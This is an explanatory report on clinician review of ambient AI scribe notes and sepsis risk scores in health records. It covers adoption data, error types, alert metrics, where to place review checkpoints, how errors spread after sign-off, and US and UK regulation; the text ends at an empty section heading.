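# Clinician review of AI outputs: checkpoints for ambient notes and risk scores in health records

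## How ambient scribes and risk scores work, and where clinicians review them

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that stores a patient's notes, results, orders and scores for other staff and systems to read. Two kinds of artificial intelligence now routinely add to it. An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. A risk model uses data in the record to calculate a risk score, which estimates the chance of an event such as sudden deterioration or sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection.

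Ambient notes and risk scores can be wrong, and other people act on them. The next doctor prescribes from the note, billing staff code from it, and a nurse with a full ward may use the scores to decide whom to see first. Most hospitals rely on a clinician to check the output before it does harm. A checkpoint is a step in the workflow where a named person must accept, change or reject an AI output before it goes further. Checkpoints for scribes and risk scores fit at different steps.

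### How widely hospitals use them

In 2025, 73% of American hospitals used ambient documentation and 70% used a model to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) bases these figures on 2,203 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey, weighted to represent the country. The share of hospitals using generative AI integrated with the EHR rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, mostly because of scribes.

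Predictive models are older, and their adoption figures are harder to compare from year to year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with the EHR in 2024. The matching figure for 2025 is 57%. The difference probably reflects changes in the surveys rather than a real fall. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, and the wording of the questions changed.

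Hospitals have adopted ambient tools unevenly. By June 2025, 62.6% of hospitals that use Epic, the EHR with the largest market share, had an ambient tool (Yang and Graetz, 2026, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*). After adjustment for size, finances and location, the share was about 70% among nonprofit hospitals and 29% among for-profit ones. The count can overstate actual use because it includes every hospital whose parent system had adopted a tool or was still installing one.

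A hospital can also answer yes to a survey when only some of its clinics have the tool, so the share of doctors who use it is much lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 28% of respondents used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. *State of AI in Medicine 2026* (2026), from the physicians' network Doximity, found that 29% of members surveyed used voice-based documentation such as scribes, up from 20% in April 2025, though the sample does not represent all physicians.

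### From conversation to signed note

In a pilot at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio, 84 clinicians used a commercial scribe for 31,931 visits. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* (Pelletier, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow in enough detail to follow it from the start.

At the start of the visit, the parent or other caregiver consented aloud, the child assented, and the clinician began recording on a personal smartphone. The phone sent the encrypted audio to cloud servers and kept no copy. Laws on recording conversations differ between US jurisdictions, but Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, argues that real consent requires more than saying yes. Patients may want to know whether anyone keeps the audio, who can hear it, whether the vendor trains models on it, and whether they can refuse without affecting their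 care.

Speech-recognition software then turns the audio into a transcript. Several wordings can fit the same sounds, so the software picks a probable one. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound similar, and that confusing them can completely change an instruction. Scribe software may also have to work out who is speaking. If it attributes correctly transcribed words to the wrong person, a doctor's question can turn into a symptom that the patient reported.

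Next, a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely continuations, wrote a note from the transcript. Kuhn stresses that each stage works only from the output of the stage before it. The language model therefore has only the transcript, which leaves out a patient's wince or a rash that the doctor saw but did not mention.

Errors in the finished draft have different names depending on where their content came from. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor (2026) collected examples from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where physicians graded draft notes from their own visits.

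- An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact that was said or known but is missing from the output. One draft left out a patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a medication change.
- A *hallucination* is content that nothing in the conversation or record supports. One draft gave a patient a history of osteoporosis without any evidence for it.
- An *accidental inclusion* is something that people really did discuss but that the draft gets wrong or pins on the wrong person. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

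The physicians at Davis reported omissions in 18% of 356 drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. The categories are not always easy to separate. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian. Nothing she said supports that, so it counts as a hallucination, but it was based on a real sentence, and a tired reader could easily miss it.

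Omissions are harder for clinicians to notice than errors that appear in the note, such as a false diagnosis. To notice that a symptom is missing, the clinician has to remember the visit or go back to the transcript.

At Akron, clinicians reviewed and edited the draft after the visit in the vendor's web portal, with the EHR open alongside. They could open the transcript but didn't have to. They then moved the text into the EHR and signed it when they closed the encounter. This *sign-off* is the clinician's approval of the draft, which makes it part of the legal record. Records and billing staff audited notes from time to time, as they had before Akron adopted the scribe.

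### From chart data to alert

The Epic Sepsis Model is a typical and very common risk score. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were running version 2, and that more than 100 still used version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the model at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

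The model uses data that staff and machines have already entered in the record, without needing a recording or a request from a clinician. Late or missing entries make its scores less reliable, and early in a stay the record may contain very little. Epic recommends disregarding version 2 scores from the first hour when the patient's blood count has not come back, because they vary too much.

The software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or in a hospital bed. Some models update more often, such as Duke University's Sepsis Watch, which does so every five minutes. Nobody approves each score, and there are too many for anyone to do so. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues counted a median of 93 scores per patient.

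The hospital chooses an *alert threshold*, the score above which the system notifies someone. The threshold needed to catch the same share of cases can differ between hospitals. To flag 60% of sepsis cases, it had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

Two measures describe how well a model performs at a given alert threshold. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis. The model sends alerts for 120 patients, including 24 of the 40 who develop sepsis.

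- *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags: 24 of 40, or 60%.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases: 24 of 120, or 20%.

Staff at this hospital must review five alerts to find one patient with sepsis. This is the *number needed to evaluate*, or 1 divided by PPV. The hospital's PPV of 20% is within the range of 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found at the same sensitivity.

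Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, found five patterns in how published deployments deliver risk scores to staff. The most common form of alert is a pop-up window that blocks the screen until the user acknowledges it. Scores can also appear on a flowsheet or dashboard that staff check when they choose, which avoids interrupting them but makes the score easy to overlook. Some hospitals build a worklist that ranks patients by risk, as one did for pharmacists looking for likely drug reactions. Others link the alert to a ready-made set of orders, or use it to page a team to the bedside.

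Someone then has to respond to the alert. A nurse might examine the patient and call a doctor, who might order cultures and antibiotics, or the nurse might judge the patient well and dismiss the alert. How staff respond depends heavily on the *alert burden*, the number of alerts they must handle in a given time. When Duke attached alerts to a general early-warning score, some patients set off more than 100 alerts a day, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts.

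### Approving a note, acting on a score

People can step in at many points along both paths, though few of those points are checkpoints in the strict sense.

| Stage | Ambient scribe | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Before it runs | The patient refuses recording, or the clinician decides that the visit does not suit a scribe | The hospital sets the threshold and chooses who receives alerts |
| Input | The clinician says examination findings aloud and makes clear who is speaking | Staff enter vital signs promptly and correct wrong ones |
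| Output | The clinician edits or discards the draft | Usually nobody: the number goes straight to the chart |
| Before it affects care | The clinician signs | A nurse or doctor assesses the patient, and a doctor approves any orders |
| Afterwards | Staff audit signed notes | The hospital tracks alerts and can move the threshold or switch the model off |

The main difference is in the output row. A note remains a draft until the clinician signs it, and the workflow makes one identifiable person responsible for reading it. A score is usually visible before anyone has checked it, so clinicians review the action it prompts rather than the score itself. For example, a nurse who answers a sepsis alert decides whether the patient needs treatment but does not correct the score, which stays in the chart either way.

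A reviewer who responds to alerts sees only the patients the model flagged. In the invented hospital, 16 of the 40 patients with sepsis never set off an alert, so reviewing the 120 alerts more carefully would not find them. Finding them depends on ordinary clinical attention, which a low score on the screen may reduce. The scribe's reviewer receives every draft, but omissions within a draft are as hard to notice as the unflagged patients.

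*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny, or to miss what the system did not flag. For example, a doctor might sign a fluent draft without noticing that it lists diabetes in a patient who has never had it, or a nurse might put off calling a doctor about a feverish, confused patient because the sepsis score is low. Kuhn suggests that the fluency of scribes' drafts contributes to this bias, because reviewers may check a note less carefully when it reads as though a clinician wrote it. This suggestion is based on how the drafts are made, not on data about how often reviewers miss errors.

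The *catch rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer corrects or stops. If 20 drafts contain a wrong dose and doctors fix 14 of them before signing, the catch rate is 70%. Errors that remain after review are called *residual error*. In this example, six wrong doses remain in notes that a doctor has signed.

Clinicians are legally responsible for the notes they sign, including those a scribe drafted, however many errors their review catches. Andrews would like vendors to share that accountability. A signature does not show whether the doctor compared each line with what the patient said or clicked through between appointments. At Davis, about 15% of the drafts with editing data entered the record unchanged. Some of those drafts surely needed no changes, but the editing data alone cannot distinguish them from drafts that nobody read.

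A hospital can have a named reviewer for every note and a named recipient for every alert and still not know whether patients are any safer. Counting corrected errors only partly shows when a clinician's check reduces risk to patients and when it only records who is responsible. It is harder to tell whether those errors would have hurt anyone, and even careful studies often rely on judgment. The severity ratings at Davis, for example, were physicians' estimates of what might happen if an error stayed in the note rather than records of actual harm.

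## Deciding which outputs need review, and at what point

Clinicians cannot check every AI output with equal care, and some outputs hardly need checking. A scribe may also produce more than the buyer expected. Besides notes, ambient scribes can write patient letters, referrals and discharge letters and fill in EHR fields, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), an evaluation of a rollout in England. These outputs go to different readers at different speeds, so a single review rule for the whole product will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

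### A procedure for placing checkpoints

1. **List every output.** The vendor's brochure is a poor guide. It is safer to run a mock visit through the software in a test copy of the EHR and write down everything that changes, including suggested codes and fields that fill themselves in.
2. **Trace who or what reads each output next.** Follow it at least two steps. A nurse may query an odd entry, but a program that imports the same entry usually won't.
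3. **Rate each output on four points.** How badly could a plausible error hurt someone? How likely is it that someone will notice later? How soon will anyone act on it? Can they undo the action?
4. **Place the checkpoint.** If an error could do serious harm that nobody can undo, a person should check the output before anyone acts on it, whatever the other ratings. If harm would be slow, mild and easy to spot, a sample may be enough.

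These ratings are judgments. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (2026) similarly sorts tasks by the consequences of error, whether clinicians can reverse the decision, and how much human judgment it needs. It assigns its tiers by structured appraisal because there are no prospective trials in intensive care to base them on. It also warns that the same output may be acceptable in one setting but not in another, so a hospital should rate a discharge letter separately for the eye clinic and the transplant unit.

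Ready-made categories are quicker to use but can mislead. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) sorts outputs by traffic-light colors. Medication summaries, draft messages to patients and risk alerts are yellow, so they require human review, local validation and audit trails. Chart summaries for a clinician to review are green and need only ordinary professional oversight. Green seems too lenient for a summary that a hurried doctor will read instead of the chart, because the doctor can't easily see what it left out.

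### Four places to put the check

An error is easiest to fix before the output enters the record, because there is only one copy and the person checking it was usually at the visit. But this requires someone to read every output. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* that clinicians often cannot check a draft during the consultation because the scribe hasn't written it yet. They check it later from memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. For this checkpoint to work, a hospital has to leave time for it soon after the visit.

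Review **after entry but before action** suits alerts and *pended orders*, which software has prepared but nobody can carry out until a prescriber signs them. The reviewer checks the output only when someone is about to act, often with the patient present and newer test results available. Until then, other people and programs can read the unchecked output. The reviewer may also know nothing about the original visit. Preston and colleagues worry that a scribe could turn a tentative discussion into a definite plan, leaving a referral clerk or another doctor to work out what the clinician meant. They present this as plausible but have not measured how often it happens.

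Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, recommend random audits that compare the audio with the note after it is signed. Audits find patterns that nobody would see in a single note, such as a template that keeps adding diagnoses, but they do little for individual patients. Suppose 100 of 5,000 signed notes contain a serious error. An auditor who reads 100 notes chosen at random should expect to find two, and has about a 13% chance of finding none. Audits also require keeping the recordings, which some patients may not want.

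**No individual review** is the only realistic choice for a score that updates every 15 minutes. The hospital relies instead on testing the model beforehand and monitoring it afterwards. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes *silent deployment*, in which the model runs on real patients but staff do not see its output. This shows how many alerts to expect and how often they would be right, but not whether staff would respond well. The paper's example of an action that software takes by itself is a predefined, low-risk step with a set route for passing difficult cases to a person. Some models can help by returning "I don't know" for patients unlike those in their training data.

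Poursoltan and colleagues expect many uses to keep a human reviewer permanently, and they do not treat more automation as the natural goal. When staff review actions after the software has taken them, the researchers ask whether anyone finds the errors while there is still time to correct them. This test is useful for any delayed check. A weekly audit is fine for billing codes, but it would find errors in insulin doses too late to correct them.

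### How an error travels after sign-off

At a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but according to Yazdany's slides, the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

If a doctor signs that line, the next clinician has no particular reason to doubt it. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at the same workshop, emergency physician Lee traced a scribe's error from the note to the problem list, then to a disease registry and the hospital's analytics database. Lee called the result "laundered history" because the next AI summary treats the error as confirmed fact.

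A 2026 exchange in *JMIR Medical Informatics* makes a similar case. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, call scribes a "gateway technology" because what they record shapes what other systems, including other AI tools, can receive and act on. They object that nobody has shown whether current scribes are safe, but add that tired, overloaded clinicians also make errors, which scribes might reduce.

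Sorin and Klang (2026) replied in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should track errors after the note is signed. If the note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know the patient mentioned it. A wrong dose may reappear in the next medication list, and if the reason for a plan is missing, a later doctor may follow the plan without knowing why. They want researchers to trace information from the visit into later notes, referrals, orders, patient instructions and AI summaries, and to check whether anyone corrected it and whether it affected care.

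Neither piece reports new data. The studies they cite mostly measure draft quality. One, for example, compared 11 AI scribes with human note-takers on five standardized visits. Evidence on how errors spread has to come from other sources, and it covers some routes much better than others.

**Copying by clinicians.** In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied notes that resident doctors wrote in one hospital's medical intensive care unit in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied text in 173 notes with medication records, results and orders, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes (86%). Nearly half the notes contained text from another author. These were human errors, and the study did not measure patient harm or show that copying caused all the errors. Outdated statements, which made up 11% of the errors, were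 the only type that became more common as the share of copied text rose.

Scribes may even make this route less common. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026) found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes across a network of emergency departments, though it did not check whether the notes were accurate.

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether summarizing software carries an unsupported diagnosis from a note into a discharge summary. They used records from 300 hospital admissions that predate AI scribes. One language model inserted the diagnosis into a note as an open possibility. Another then wrote the hospital-course section of a discharge summary from the altered record, and again from a matched version without the diagnosis. With the main summarizing model, the planted diagnosis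 carried over in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores did not reflect the problem.

The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed. That is milder than Lee's "laundered history", at least after one round of summarizing, but it could still affect patients. A clinician on the team examined 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

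**Billing codes.** Dai and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's figure that Riverside Health in Virginia documented 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise risk-adjusted insurance payments when clinicians used the scribe. The extra diagnoses may be real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out, so the increase does not show that the codes were wrong. But an invented diagnosis can also raise a payment, which gives the organization that receives the money less reason to look for it. Dai and colleagues advise hospitals to turn off automatic acceptance and make clinicians actively review diagnoses and billing elements.

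*Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) argues that scribe errors could distort risk scores. Its example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed poorly at Michigan. The paper attributes this partly to variable documentation but acknowledges that scribes did not cause it. Scribe errors could, however, affect a model that reads clinical notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a sepsis model that, when uncertain, uses a language model to search the notes for conditions that mimic sepsis. A hallucinated diagnosis in a scribe's note could in principle change that model's score. A model that uses only structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, would be affected only if the scribe's output changed those fields.

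Errors can also begin before the scribe drafts anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) found that, in simulated visits with an interpreter, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. Clinicians who don't speak the patient's language have little chance of catching these errors at sign-off.

None of these studies follows a scribe's error from a signed note to a later clinician's decision, so they provide no estimate of how often this happens. One reason to check early is that errors take less work to fix before sign-off, when one person corrects one line. After sign-off, someone has to find every copy, and amending the note may leave the registry, the referral letter and last week's summary unchanged.

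### One visit, five outputs

A man with heart failure tells his doctor that lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, makes him cough. The doctor stops it and prescribes losartan instead, but the AI scribe writes "continue lisinopril" in its draft of the visit note. Taking both drugs can raise his potassium to a dangerous level and damage his kidneys. The system also updates a score for his risk of hospital admission in the next 30 days. A nurse uses this score to decide which patients to phone.

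| Output | Who reads it next | If it is wrong | Checkpoint | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Later clinicians, coders, summarizing software | Possibly serious; omissions are hard to notice; someone may act within hours or years; copies survive a correction | Before entry: the doctor reads and signs it soon after the visit | The doctor was in the room, and there is only one copy |
| Medication-list change | Prescribers, pharmacists, software that checks for interactions | Serious; a pharmacist may notice; someone may act the same day; the list is easy to fix, but a swallowed dose is not | Before entry: the doctor accepts or rejects each drug, with automatic acceptance off | Later prescribers start from this list |
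| Pended order for losartan | The pharmacy | Serious; a pharmacist may notice; the pharmacy may act within minutes of signature; the doctor can cancel only until the patient takes it | After entry, before action: the doctor checks it against the corrected list, then signs | Nobody can dispense the drug until the doctor signs |
| Patient summary | The patient and his family | Serious; no clinician may see it again; he may act that evening; it is hard to recall | Before release: the doctor or a nurse compares its drugs and warnings with the corrected list | He may follow it at home with nobody there to question it |
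| Updated risk score | The nurse who makes the calls | Moderate; a wrongly low score is hard to notice; the nurse acts within days; a late call may still help | No review of the number itself; the nurse reads the chart before calling, and staff sample low-scoring patients each month | A needless call does little harm, but a missed patient never reaches the nurse |

The medication list gets its own checkpoint because scribes handle drug names unreliably. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that in one Dutch-language clinic, the scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". That error is easy to spot, but the clinic also caught a more believable one, "Advice: continue chemotherapy", in a cardiology draft written after a patient had described their cancer history.

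The order of the checks matters as much as their number. If the software writes the note and the patient summary separately from the same transcript, correcting "continue lisinopril" in the note may leave it in the summary. A designer can test for this by changing one drug in a test draft and seeing which other outputs change. If none do, the doctor should settle the medication list first, then check the medication order and the summary against it.

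The ratings also depend on what people do with an output. If the same kind of score triggered a sepsis alert on a ward, a nurse would need to assess the patient within minutes, so reviewing a monthly sample would be far too slow.

### Should clinicians review everything?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use, according to *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), although the law does not necessarily require everything they recommend. The doctors' indemnity organization Medical Protection also wants a clinician to validate and sign off outputs (Medical Brief, 2026).

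The argument for reviewing every output is strong where nobody can predict which ones will be wrong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) anticipates selective oversight, in which staff reject outputs that a test predicts will fail, accept those it predicts will succeed, and review only the borderline ones. To do this with ambient notes, a hospital would need a way to detect drafts that are well written but omit something important, such as the patient's chest pain. Until it has one, clinicians who review only some drafts will sign some bad ones unread.

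Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that universal review rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and reliably correct complex software at the same time. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had already warned against depending on watchfulness in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. Preston and colleagues cite research across industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability is a workable answer to automation bias. A signature does not guarantee that reviewers have what a commentary outlined in Duke Health's *Comment* (2026) says they need: knowledge of the system, time, the authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene.

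A doctor with 20 visits and 30 minutes for checking has 90 seconds per visit. If the doctor splits that time equally among the five outputs in the example, each gets 18 seconds, and the hospital can still report that a clinician reviewed everything.

Medical Economics (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, human correction is likely to make results worse. This argument may eventually apply to some risk scores, but it applies poorly to visit notes because the doctor knows things about the visit that the recording didn't capture.

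There is little direct evidence to settle the dispute. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 11 of them on documentation and administration. All 11 relied on human review and sign-off, so they cannot show what would happen with less human oversight.

For now, the sensible course is to keep a clinician's sign-off on every note but spend most of the checking time on drugs, diagnoses and instructions to patients. Hospitals should not count a quick skim of the rest as protection. They can also reduce the amount of text that needs checking. Preston and colleagues question whether software has to write the whole note, and suggest that clinicians could keep writing the clinically important judgments themselves. Yazdany already writes the assessment and plan herself, never using the scribe's draft, because writing is how she thinks the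 case through.

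## What regulators and the law expect of the reviewer

Few rules specify how a clinician should check an AI output. Device regulators decide what vendors may sell, and some of their decisions depend on whether a clinician could check the output. Courts get involved later, if a patient is harmed and sues. A hospital can therefore buy a lawful product and have a clinician sign every output, yet find no official standard for how carefully the clinician must read it.

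### The four criteria in US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance is not binding, but it shows vendors which products the agency intends to pursue.

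The FDA (2026) exempts software only if it meets all four of the criteria in the statute:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes readings from the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
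4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion keeps more software under device regulation than it seems to. Software that analyzes a pattern remains a device, and while a single blood glucose result is medical information, the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Vital signs from separate clinic visits generally don't form a pattern, but in one example the FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as one, even when the software takes them from the EHR. The agency accepts that there is a continuum between medical information and patterns, and many hospital risk scores probably fall somewhere along it.

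The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the September 2022 version. Under the older version, software failed the third criterion if it gave one specific recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease, which gave vendors a reason to display lists of options. Since January 6, 2026, the FDA has said that it will not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Under this policy of *enforcement discretion*, the software may still legally be a device, but the agency chooses not to act.

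In one of its examples, the FDA says it will not regulate a model that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same model if the model predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 with what it called a minor correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. In the 2022 version, urgency counted against software under the third criterion, but the main discussion of urgency is now under the fourth.

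### Independent review, the fourth criterion

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that vendors give clinicians four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the data it needs, how staff should obtain them and how good they must be;
- a plain-language account of how the vendor developed and tested the algorithm, including whose data it used and what the validation studies found;
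- facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing or unexpected values.

A vendor can't avoid this by saying that the algorithm is proprietary. Overloading the clinician with detail isn't acceptable either, because the agency wants the facts most relevant to the decision to come first. It adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can follow the explanation.

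In one FDA example, a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease passes because it identifies the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria and reports any missing data. In another, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor, despite having plenty of time, cannot see which inputs it used, whether the vendor tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

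The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation, even if the information is available. The agency also reasons that urgency increases automation bias.

The FDA sensibly regulates the software where it expects the clinician's check to be weak, instead of asking the clinician to try harder. But the criterion concerns what the vendor intends and provides, so a product can pass even if no clinician ever opens the explanation. A hospital should treat a pass as a sign that review is possible, and find out separately whether clinicians do it.

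### Applying the criteria to a sepsis alert and a scribe

FDA guidance explicitly classifies software as a device if it analyzes a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and then alerts a professional. The guidance contains no example of an ambient scribe, so the scribe columns below are inferences from its other examples.

| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Scribe that only drafts the note | Scribe that also suggests diagnoses |
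|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Depends on the data: closely repeated readings may be a pattern | Probably met: ordinary conversation is not a medical signal | Probably met, unless it analyzes the patient's voice or cough for disease |
| 2. Medical information | Met if it uses ordinary record data | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Failed: it gives a specific diagnostic output | Hardly applies: it records the doctor's plan and adds none | Probably met if the doctor remains free to reject the suggestion |
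| 4. Independent review | Failed: the decision is time-critical | Hardly applies: there is no recommendation to review | Depends on whether the doctor can see the basis and has time to consider it |

Whether a sepsis alert is exempt from FDA device regulation depends on what the software is for, so adding a nurse to the workflow does not make it exempt. Calling a product a "device" does not mean the FDA has reviewed it. A hospital should ask the vendor for proof of authorization and compare the authorized use with how it plans to use the product.

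A slower risk score is harder to classify. The FDA will not regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it treats software as a device if the software predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure. The 30-day score in the earlier example of the man with heart failure could fall into either category. It is more like the transplant software if it relies on diagnoses and past admissions, but closely matches the FDA's device example if it uses daily readings from a wearable.

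The decision-support exemption is mostly irrelevant to a plain scribe, because the scribe is not meant to recommend anything. The Cures Act has separate exclusions for some administrative and record-keeping software. Each feature the vendor adds brings a scribe closer to regulation. For a scribe that proposes a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned, the nearest FDA example is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation. The agency will not enforce device rules against that software as long as a professional is supposed to review, revise and finalize the result. A scribe that listened to coughs to diagnose bronchitis would be a device, and the FDA gives an almost identical example.

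Having a clinician check the patient summary before release may matter legally as well as clinically. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, while software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers can be exempt. A vendor that offers to send summaries straight to patients should be able to explain its regulatory position.

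### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, also classifies products by their intended use. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, from the health technology site HTN, describes the agency's 2026 guidance on ambient voice technology, the usual British name for scribes. Under the current framework, some of these products qualify as medical devices, but those intended only to transcribe, summarize conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review do not. The MHRA advises users of these unregulated products to consider carefully what information and practices they need for safe deployment.

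An AI scribe stays outside device regulation partly because its description includes clinician review of the drafts. If clinicians stop reading the drafts, the product's legal status stays the same, but the hospital loses its main safeguard.

NHS England had taken a stricter view in its April 2025 guidance. It thought a product that used generative AI to summarize consultations would probably be a medical device. It also expected hospitals to carry out a clinical safety assessment before deployment and clinicians to review the output. A hospital that wrote its policy in 2025 should compare it with the MHRA's newer position. The change in device status doesn't remove the hospital's own safety duties.

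Even a product registered as a device may not have been independently assessed, because manufacturers can declare their own software to be Class I, the lowest risk class, and register it without such an assessment. Many AI products have reached the market this way, and the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare concluded that some may need more oversight before deployment.

The MHRA set up this Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. The Commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026, and the government accepted all 44 on October 6 in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance commits ministers to a direction and some first steps, but it does not yet change what a hospital or a doctor must do.

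The Commission heard from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), they broadly supported AI in healthcare, provided it came with strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about when staff use it. The Health Foundation, a research charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public, for whom accuracy was the top priority and human oversight a critical condition. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes the same point about oversight and gives it as a reason to value clinicians' role.

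People can want oversight without having a specific checking method in mind, so a signature on every note may or may not satisfy them. In a commentary on the report, ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, warns that AI systems can undermine human judgment and that a "human in the loop" can become superficial governance, with the person responsible only in name.

The Commission mainly wants to spread responsibility more widely. HTN reports that it wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a provider should set out which risk controls each has promised, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The health departments should also develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to deploy a product. The Commission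 also wants patients to be able to get redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

Other recommendations would reduce how much depends on the individual reviewer. New models would start under close supervision, and monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, HSSIB, England's patient-safety investigator, welcomed a proposal for MHRA guidance to manufacturers on human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their use of equipment. Such guidance could help reviewers more than another reminder to be careful, because manufacturers control how many clicks it takes to reach the transcript.

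Clinicians still lack a settled account of their duties. According to Bone (2026) in *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says*, the Commission's report said that professionals need clarity about their responsibilities when they use AI. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the bodies that regulate UK health professions, held a workshop alongside the Commission's work because responsibility and oversight were urgent areas of uncertainty. The MHRA tells professionals in *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) that the recommendations could clarify responsibilities and support their judgment.

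### Australia, the European Union and California

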